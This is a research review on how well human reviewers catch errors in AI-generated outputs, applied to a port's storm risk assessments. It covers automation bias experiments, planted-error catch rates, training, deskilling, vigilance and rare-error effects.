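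Someone could also mistake a real error for a test, which is more dangerous. An analyst who makes this mistake does no harm if they still report the error, but a harbour master who waits for the deputy to say it was a test could lose the time needed to clear the berths. The port should therefore treat every report as real until the deputy confirms it is a test.

Testers can plant only the errors they think of. They can include the wind at the berths because somebody at the port already knows about the ridge. If nobody knew, the analysts could score 200 out of 200 and still approve the airfield forecast on the night of the storm.

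## How often reviewers catch planted errors in experiments

The port's test plan required analysts to catch 80 percent of wrong assessments. In the most comparable experiments, people reached that rate only for the simplest mistakes, such as a wrong digit. They typically caught between a quarter and a half of the errors that took judgement or specialist knowledge to find. None of these experiments used storm assessments, and some measured something other than a catch rate.

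### Wrong numbers taken from a table

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure presented as extracted by an AI, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make with such tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

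| Type of error | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| A wrong digit or invented number | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| A number that breaks the rules on what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, and one required figures to cover the whole company. A number that covers only part of the company can be in the table, under the right year, and still be the wrong answer.

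Missing knowledge also caused false alarms. Only 21 percent of people accepted a correct figure that came with one table. To see that it was correct, they had to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

About half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, and their overall accuracy was about the same as that of the others (68 percent against 66 percent). The extra typing seems to have affected their willingness to reject figures (response bias) more than their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones (sensitivity). Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong didn't matter either, though three tables gave participants little experience of the system.

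Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Among them, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The sceptics also raised more false alarms, but they were more accurate overall.

Everyone in the experiment extracted the figures with an AI's suggestion. The catch rates therefore measure how many errors people missed, but not whether they would have made fewer errors working from the tables alone.

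### Faulty drafts and scores

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) of 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. The physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to address the errors adequately. If that range describes each error separately, the catch rate was 25 to 35 percent per error. Every message came with a draft, so this study, too, has no figure for physicians writing their own replies.

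The physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI reviewers do much worse on omissions. There were only four faulty drafts, so this is weak evidence that people find omissions no harder to catch.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested people who had formed their own view before seeing the AI's. Twelve experts with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted.

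The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted, and with 10 percent of the scores that the AI got about right. They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29 percent of planted scores that were two points out and 55 percent of those that were four points out. They caught 51 percent of the scores that were too generous and 40 percent of those that were too harsh. An expert who chose the middle of the agreement scale did not count as catching the error, so the 44 percent may leave out some experts who had doubts.

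When shown a planted error, the experts changed their own scores 21 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without revising their ratings. But these experts had already given their own scores, so leaving them unchanged was often the right response to a bad suggestion. Of the changed scores, 17 percent moved towards the planted error and away from the reference answer, which is under 4 percent of all scores exposed to a planted error. The duty analyst at the port is in a riskier position, because an analyst who starts from the AI's two pages and changes nothing approves any errors in them.

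### Wrong estimates of risk

The best-known experiment on misleading risk ratings is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, from 2023. Radiologists report how suspicious a mammogram looks on a scale called BI-RADS, and the category helps determine whether the patient has a biopsy. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

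| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference between the columns combines the harm done by wrong advice with any help the right suggestions gave. The two effects can't be separated because the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 percent correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40.

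Two later experiments compared people with and without AI. In one, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. The readers made more errors of omission when the AI missed a cancer. In those cases, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. They also looked at those cases less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

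In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw its markings. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

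Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, came closest to testing an AI-generated risk assessment. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report included an AI's estimate of cancer risk, as a percentage, and a statement interpreting it. Each case had two versions, and each resident saw only one of them. In the first version, the estimate agreed with the judgement of two radiologists, and in the second, it differed from the first estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points.

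The residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check the following year, 84 percent of the time when the AI's estimate was sound and 67 percent of the time when it was wrong. Nearly all of this drop came from residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77 to 45 percent. More advanced residents' accuracy fell from 91 to 89 percent. When the patient had cancer and the AI's estimate was too low, the junior residents chose the right step in 12 of 25 answers, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was sound.

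Half of the wrong estimates were off by at least 41 points. A reviewer at the port is more likely to see a smaller error, such as an estimate of 10 percent that should have been 25 percent. An error of that size is less suspicious but still large enough to reverse the decision.

### Whether the AI label makes a difference

People might miss the same mistakes in a colleague's work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The suggested mark was either too harsh (four answers were right, so a fair mark was 8) or too lenient (one answer was right, so a fair mark was 2). The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had suggested the mark, and told the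 others that an AI grading system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

The researchers measured how far that mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 alone was 3 points away.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The paper's main result is that the distance was 22 percent larger for a harsh mark when it was labelled as AI, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age and education. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by about 14 percent. Neither percentage is a catch rate, and one can't be calculated from the averages. An average distance of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers corrected the mark fully and the other half left it alone, or that every teacher corrected it halfway.

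For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A separate analysis that combined both versions found a significant difference between them.

The teachers had the answer key, so a lack of information can't explain why they left so much of the error in place. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect on harsh marks to how able the teachers thought the AI was. This explanation is weak because teachers in both versions rated the AI as less able than the colleague, and they gave these ratings only after marking the exercise.

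Even for harsh marks, most of the errors that teachers left uncorrected under the AI label also went uncorrected under a colleague's name. Sánchez describes an experiment with physicians in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. An organisation that has never measured how often its staff catch one another's mistakes may therefore blame the AI for a problem that existed before the AI was introduced.

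The experts who checked EduPanel's scores missed more than half of the planted errors, even though they had been warned that AI can make mistakes. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou said it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong".

### Better results despite missed errors

People can miss most of an AI's errors and still make better decisions with it than without it. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse when the task was to make a decision than when it was to create something.

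Trials of AI in medicine since then have given mixed results. In one that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors gained more from a customised version of GPT-4, but they still did no better than the AI alone.

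Breast screening has produced stronger evidence of benefit. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists. The radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the ordinary group, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Dratsch and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply on the same kind of task. The two results are compatible because the Dratsch experiment measured what happens when the AI is wrong, and made it wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be.

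Sánchez suggests another reason AI has helped more with images than with difficult diagnoses. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, checking a two-page storm assessment is more like checking a diagnosis, at least for an analyst who must judge whether the whole argument fits the harbour.

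### A worked example

The following illustrative calculation applies the catch rate and false-alarm rate from EduPanel to the port's 1,000 assessments, 5 percent of which are wrong.

- Of the 50 wrong assessments, analysts flag 44 percent, or 22, and miss 28.
- Of the 950 correct assessments, they wrongly flag 10 percent, or 95.
- They flag 117 assessments in all, of which fewer than one in five is actually wrong.
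- They leave 883 unflagged: 855 that are correct and the 28 they missed.

The share of unflagged assessments that are still wrong is therefore 28/883, or about 3.2 percent. In general, if *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, it is

*w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

Before the review, any given assessment had a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Afterwards, an assessment that the analyst passed had a 3.2 percent chance. The analysts did better than someone flagging 117 assessments at random, who would catch only about six of the wrong ones. But a harbour master who hears that an assessment was "checked" may well think the chance of error is much closer to zero.

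If a second person spends twenty minutes checking each of the 117 flagged assessments, 95 of which are false alarms, that takes 39 hours a year. If the port instead rejects every flagged assessment without a second check, the review does more good than harm only if the benefit of catching an error is more than about 4.3 times the harm of a false alarm.

Catch rates from the other experiments give quite different results. For simplicity, the table keeps the false-alarm rate at 10 percent throughout.

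| Catch rate | Wrong assessments caught | Wrong assessments missed | Unflagged assessments still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, about the rate for the physicians' messages | 15 | 35 | 3.9% |
| 44%, as in EduPanel | 22 | 28 | 3.2% |
| 82%, as for wrong digits in *Bias in the Loop* | 41 | 9 | 1.0% |

### Why the rates differ

The experiments use different definitions of catching an error, and they set the AI's error rate far higher than that of the port's system.

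| Experiment | Share of AI outputs made wrong | What counted as success | Success rate on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of 7 | Marking the figure as incorrect | 31% to 82%, by type of error |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 | Dealing with the error before sending the message | about 25% to 35% |
| Dong and colleagues | 34 of 120, of which 26 counted | Disagreeing with the AI's score | 44% |
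| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | Giving the right category | 20% to 46%, by experience |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half | Recommending the right next step | 67% |

The last two rows may include people who never noticed that the AI was wrong. A resident who ignores the AI's percentage and reads the report carefully can recommend a biopsy without noticing the AI's error. In the study of patient messages, by contrast, a physician had to notice the error and act on it, so someone who noticed a small mistake but decided it wasn't worth fixing would count as having missed it.

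Catch rates probably differ between studies mainly because the right answer was easier to find in some than in others. In *Bias in the Loop*, the same people looking at the same kind of table caught 82 percent of wrong digits, which they could find by comparing two numbers. They caught 31 percent of numbers that broke the rules, which they could find only by reading the rule, understanding it and applying it to an unfamiliar company. A gap this large can therefore arise without any difference in motivation or incentives between studies.

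However, reviewers don't always catch an error even when the information they need is on the page, as the Greek teachers showed with the answer key beside them. The teachers may also have accepted 5 as a reasonable, if slightly strict, mark. Reviewers of risk assessments can give the AI similar benefit of the doubt. An analyst who would have written 40 percent may let 30 percent stand because a sensible person could have chosen it.

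The teaching experts also gave their own scores before they saw the AI's, whereas the physicians started from a finished draft. We can't be confident that this difference explains the higher catch rate in EduPanel, because the tasks differed in almost every other way too.

### From experiments to real assessments

Experimenters have to plant errors with known answers, which makes them easier to find than some of the errors that matter most. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but discarded eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. The airfield forecast is also an error that reviewers can find only with outside knowledge. People caught 44 percent of the errors they could verify from the video, so reviewers checking contextual relevance may catch fewer. Identifying aircraft with an AI's help is closer to military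 work than marking exercises is, but experiments on it also rely on cases where the researchers know the answer.

Real reviewers have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. The port's analyst can call a harbour pilot, whereas the online workers couldn't telephone the company whose emissions they were checking. Real reviewers also have more reason to be careful, because carelessness could hurt a patient or lose a ship. A reviewer who knows the subject and has time to make inquiries might do much better than these figures. But real errors are rarer than the planted ones, which were chosen to be large enough to notice.

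Many of these studies use expert judgement as the right answer. One of the teaching videos placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If the researchers had treated the experts' view as the truth, they would have scored the AI's correct objection as an error and credited any expert who rejected it with catching one. An organisation that grades its reviewers against the opinion of senior staff runs the same risk.

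The outcome of a forecast may not be known for months, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether the forecast was sound. If an AI gives a 30 percent chance to events that happen half the time, it takes about 45 independent forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. An office that issues one forecast a week, each about events six months ahead, would wait about 16 months for that many results. Its reviewers would have had to approve or reject each forecast before learning whether their decision was right.

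Researchers can plant errors in a risk assessment to test, without waiting for the outcome, whether reviewers catch mistakes that somebody can identify today, such as a misquoted source, faulty arithmetic or a forecast for the wrong place. Such a test can't show whether reviewers would notice that a well-sourced, carefully argued estimate of 30 percent should be 50 percent.

Reviewing cases one at a time may never reveal that kind of error. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its warnings with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge the model's accuracy across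 a population. A doctor could have checked every alert carefully and still not have known how many patients with sepsis never triggered one.

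## Whether expertise and training make reviewers more reliable

Wrong AI estimates of cancer risk misled junior radiology residents far more than advanced ones. But subject expertise and knowledge of AI are both different from practice in checking, which an experienced reviewer who has taken a course on AI may still lack. A harbour pilot knows how the wind behaves at the outer berths. A software engineer may know nothing about wind but know that language models invent citations. An auditor may know little about either, but has spent years tracing claims to their sources and finding out which ones were wrong. Each might catch an error in the storm assessment that the other two would miss.

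### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

The largest experiment on this question in a military setting is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. Participants compared the wings and tail with a guide. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. Then came ten real rounds, the last five harder than the first, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. Each round had three steps:

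1. The participant identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy.
2. A "team member" gave its own identification. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also said that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through them.
3. The participant saw their first answer again and could keep it or switch.

In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing. Participants could not know this, so it was reasonable for them to trust the well-tested adviser more.

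Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. Those who had got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got none right.

Horowitz and Kahn also gave each person a score from 0 to 1 for background in AI, based on a short quiz, their familiarity with the subject, and their experience with programming and AI applications. Their model predicts that people with the lowest scores switch after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The figure rises to 25 percent for people with some background and falls to 16 percent at the top of the scale. They compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

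The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it counts every switch after AI advice, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. People in the middle of the scale may have been correcting more of their own mistakes. Few participants scored near the top. About three-quarters scored below 0.31, and the highest score was 0.86. The 16 percent appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score. At 0.86, the published coefficients give about 19 percent. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) also points out that people who use AI can underestimate their own ability as well as overestimate it, depending on the task and on how the AI presents its answers. The port therefore has little reason to fear that a short course on AI would make its analysts worse.

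### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched about half as often:

| Adviser | Civilians who switched | Cadets who switched |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
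| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

(The paper's summary tables put overall switching at 23 percent for civilians and 14 percent for cadets, about twice as high as these figures. The difference between the groups is therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.)

Neither group cared much whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. An organisation would want its reviewers to respond as the cadets did, provided that well-tested advisers were more accurate.

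To see who followed bad advice, Kahn and colleagues looked only at advice from the AI in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide.

| Outcome | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Switched to follow right advice, or did not switch after wrong advice | 731 (45.9%) | 267 (51.7%) |
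| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |

The paper calls the first row automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. The first row's percentages are shares of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, civilians followed it an estimated 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent, according to the paper's statistical model.

The second row probably doesn't measure aversion. The totals are about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI agreed with a right first answer. Someone who keeps a right answer after the AI confirms it hasn't rejected any advice. If the cadets' first answers were right more often, they had fewer chances to reject good advice, so the similar percentages don't show that they were just as averse to it. The table also doesn't support the paper's conclusion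 that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

The gap in the first row is harder to dismiss, but it may not come from military training or lessons about AI. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. Many of the civilians were therefore close to guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice from a system that has supposedly been tested, so it would be harsh to call that a bias.

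The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But five questions with two possible answers each are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of skill's effect. In the same model, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, near the peak of the curve fitted by Horowitz and Kahn, at about 0.42. If that curve applied to the cadets, they should have been among the most easily swayed, although the two studies calculated the score slightly differently.

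The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from all nine countries. Only 43 percent of them were men, compared with 72 percent of the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a little course credit. Above all, cadets are students, while serving officers have more experience but are also busier and have superiors who may want an answer quickly. The experiment is good evidence that some groups resist wrong advice better than others, but not good evidence of why.

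### Experts who still defer

Subject expertise has the best support of the three. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three used experts on tasks from their own jobs and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on familiar tasks. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier research came from participants who had no incentive to check carefully. If so, experiments with online workers exaggerate how often the port's analysts would defer to the AI. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from expertise and how much from caring about the result.

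Experts still defer to AI, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates in front of them. They were more accurate on average with the AI, but in about 7 percent of cases they replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own earlier one.

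Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment and the Greek teachers often answered wrongly after a wrong suggestion.

Relying less on the AI helps only when the AI is wrong. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI, and those best at answering were not reliably the best at using that help. One strong team ignored good advice too often, while one weak team accepted too much bad advice. Teams of middling ability best balanced these two errors.

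A harbour pilot who can spot the error in the airfield forecast may also reject a sound forecast because it contradicts thirty years of experience. The port therefore needs to record its pilots' false alarms as well as the errors they catch.

### What training changes

Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough to keep reviewers from accepting them. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

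Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. Errors were planted in only three of those cases. If they did not lower scores in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

This is a large effect for people who had recently spent 20 hours learning about the problem. The training was not sufficient, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it leaves open whether the training helped. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians did a similar task. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher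 than those who saw only the recommendations. Trained people could evidently still benefit from being told which recommendations to doubt.

Training with many examples has had better results. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government analysts. The analysts judged whether 40 images were real photographs or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute session with an expert, and then judged another 40. Half saw the two sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't explain the improvement.

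Before the training session, the analysts were right 72 percent of the time, about the same as members of the public in earlier research. Their profession gave them no visible advantage at a task they don't normally practise. The session raised their accuracy by about 9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 15. Most of the gain came from analysts mistaking fewer real photographs for fakes. They became better at telling real images from fake ones, with no significant change in how readily they called an image fake.

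The gain was also narrow. Accuracy on portraits rose by about 40 points, but accuracy on the other kinds of image did not change significantly. Kamali and colleagues suspect that analysts had been looking for odd hands and bodies, which portraits rarely show, and that the session taught them to look for waxy skin and other signs visible in a face. The researchers tested the analysts immediately after the session, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. Spotting fake photographs is also a different task from checking risk assessments.

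For the port, the narrowness matters more than the average. A course made up of invented citations will probably make analysts better at finding invented citations. To get better at judging contextual relevance, they would need to work through assessments that used the wrong berth, hours or kind of ship, and learn each time what they had missed. Some courses include this kind of check. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 30-minute workshop for hospital residents, teaches them to examine an AI's answer internally, verify it against outside sources and then ask whether it applies in context. It also teaches them to match their scrutiny to the clinical risk.

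Reviewers need feedback to improve with practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people used an AI's reported confidence to predict whether its answer was right, and they improved over repeated trials, even when the researchers had reversed the signal so that high confidence meant low accuracy. The port's analysts rarely get such clear feedback from ordinary work, but planted errors could provide it.

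Merely seeing an AI make errors may lower people's opinion of it without helping them recognize those errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people first watched an AI tool draw diagrams with an error rate of 10, 30 or 50 percent. The more errors they saw, the less they were willing to pay to use the tool, which is a sensible reaction to a bad tool.

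### Losing the skill to check

Even a well-trained reviewer may get worse after years of using AI. The most often cited evidence comes from Poland, where four endoscopy centres introduced AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a comparison of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of procedures before and 22.4 percent after.

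This could mean that the doctors had come to depend on the marks. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections from other researchers. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. And two other measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

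In a later Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of such an AI system. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. The margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23 percent, so the trial makes a large loss of skill less likely but does not rule out a smaller one.

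People can also do worse within minutes of losing AI help. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with an AI that the researchers then took away. Those who had used the AI solved 76 percent of the last three problems, while the others solved 89 percent. The AI group also skipped more problems, so some of the gap may reflect a loss of patience rather than ability.

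*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study closer to a reviewer's work, in which people checked claims with AI help over several weeks. They were more accurate with the help, but their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined from week to week. This effect may depend on how people use the AI. In high-school mathematics, unrestricted access to AI lowered students' scores when they later worked without it, but a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm.

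The colonoscopy studies may understate the risk for the port. Doctors who use the AI still perform the whole examination themselves, with marks on the screen. Analysts used to build a storm assessment from the forecast, the tide gauge and a call to the pilots. Now they read two finished pages, so they no longer practise most of the job. The analysts who can spot the airfield forecast today learned about the ridge by writing assessments, but their successors may never have written one. The port could have every analyst write one assessment a month from the raw data before seeing the AI's version, then have a pilot go through it with them.

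## How time, volume and rare errors limit reviewers

An analyst who knows about the ridge can still miss the airfield forecast, perhaps in the sixth hour of a shift or after a year in which every assessment was right. Psychologists have found that people detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and check a system less when it has usually been right. Most of this research used dials and pictures, so applying it to written assessments requires some care.

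### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be attentive did not. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 percent over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

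Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become less sensitive to signals, become less willing to report them, or stop looking for a while. Requiring the port's analysts to pass on every doubt might make them more willing to report, but it would not help an analyst who has stopped reading.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A storm assessment also stays in view, but reviewing forty in a row would probably still tire anyone.

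### Rare errors

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* says that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and answer sooner that no target is there.

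*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "absent", but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from non-targets. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

Some of this shift is sensible, because when only one assessment in 200 is wrong, a larger share of the suspicious-looking ones will turn out to be fine. But if a miss harms the port far more than a false alarm does, analysts should still report weak suspicions.

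The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1 percent. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses, possibly because the task was easy. Feedback after every image made the shift larger, presumably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Reviewers outside the laboratory seldom get such feedback.

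Attempts to help reviewers catch rare errors have mostly had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Planting errors for reviewers to find is similar, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did no better than having two people read each image.

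In the experiments that measured how often people catch AI errors, the AI was wrong far more often than the port's software is. If people reading text miss errors more often when they are rare, as people searching pictures do with rare targets, the port's analysts will catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did. These experiments did not test whether readers behave this way.

### A system that has usually been right

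*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) cites a finding that steadily accurate automation produces more automation bias than automation of varying accuracy. In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. They knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

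For some people the software caught the same share of faults in every ten-minute block, either 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent. For the others it alternated between those two levels. After about 40 minutes, people with the alternating software were catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while people with the steady software still caught few. Whether the steady software was good or poor made no significant difference, so its consistency seems to have made people less watchful more than its accuracy did. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed an effect of accuracy. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable.

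Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern among 40 people, but it disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job. An analyst with no other duties may still miss errors, because Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias in single tasks too, typically ones in which people had to diagnose a problem and checking the advice was complicated. Reviewing a storm assessment is closer to those tasks than to watching four gauges.

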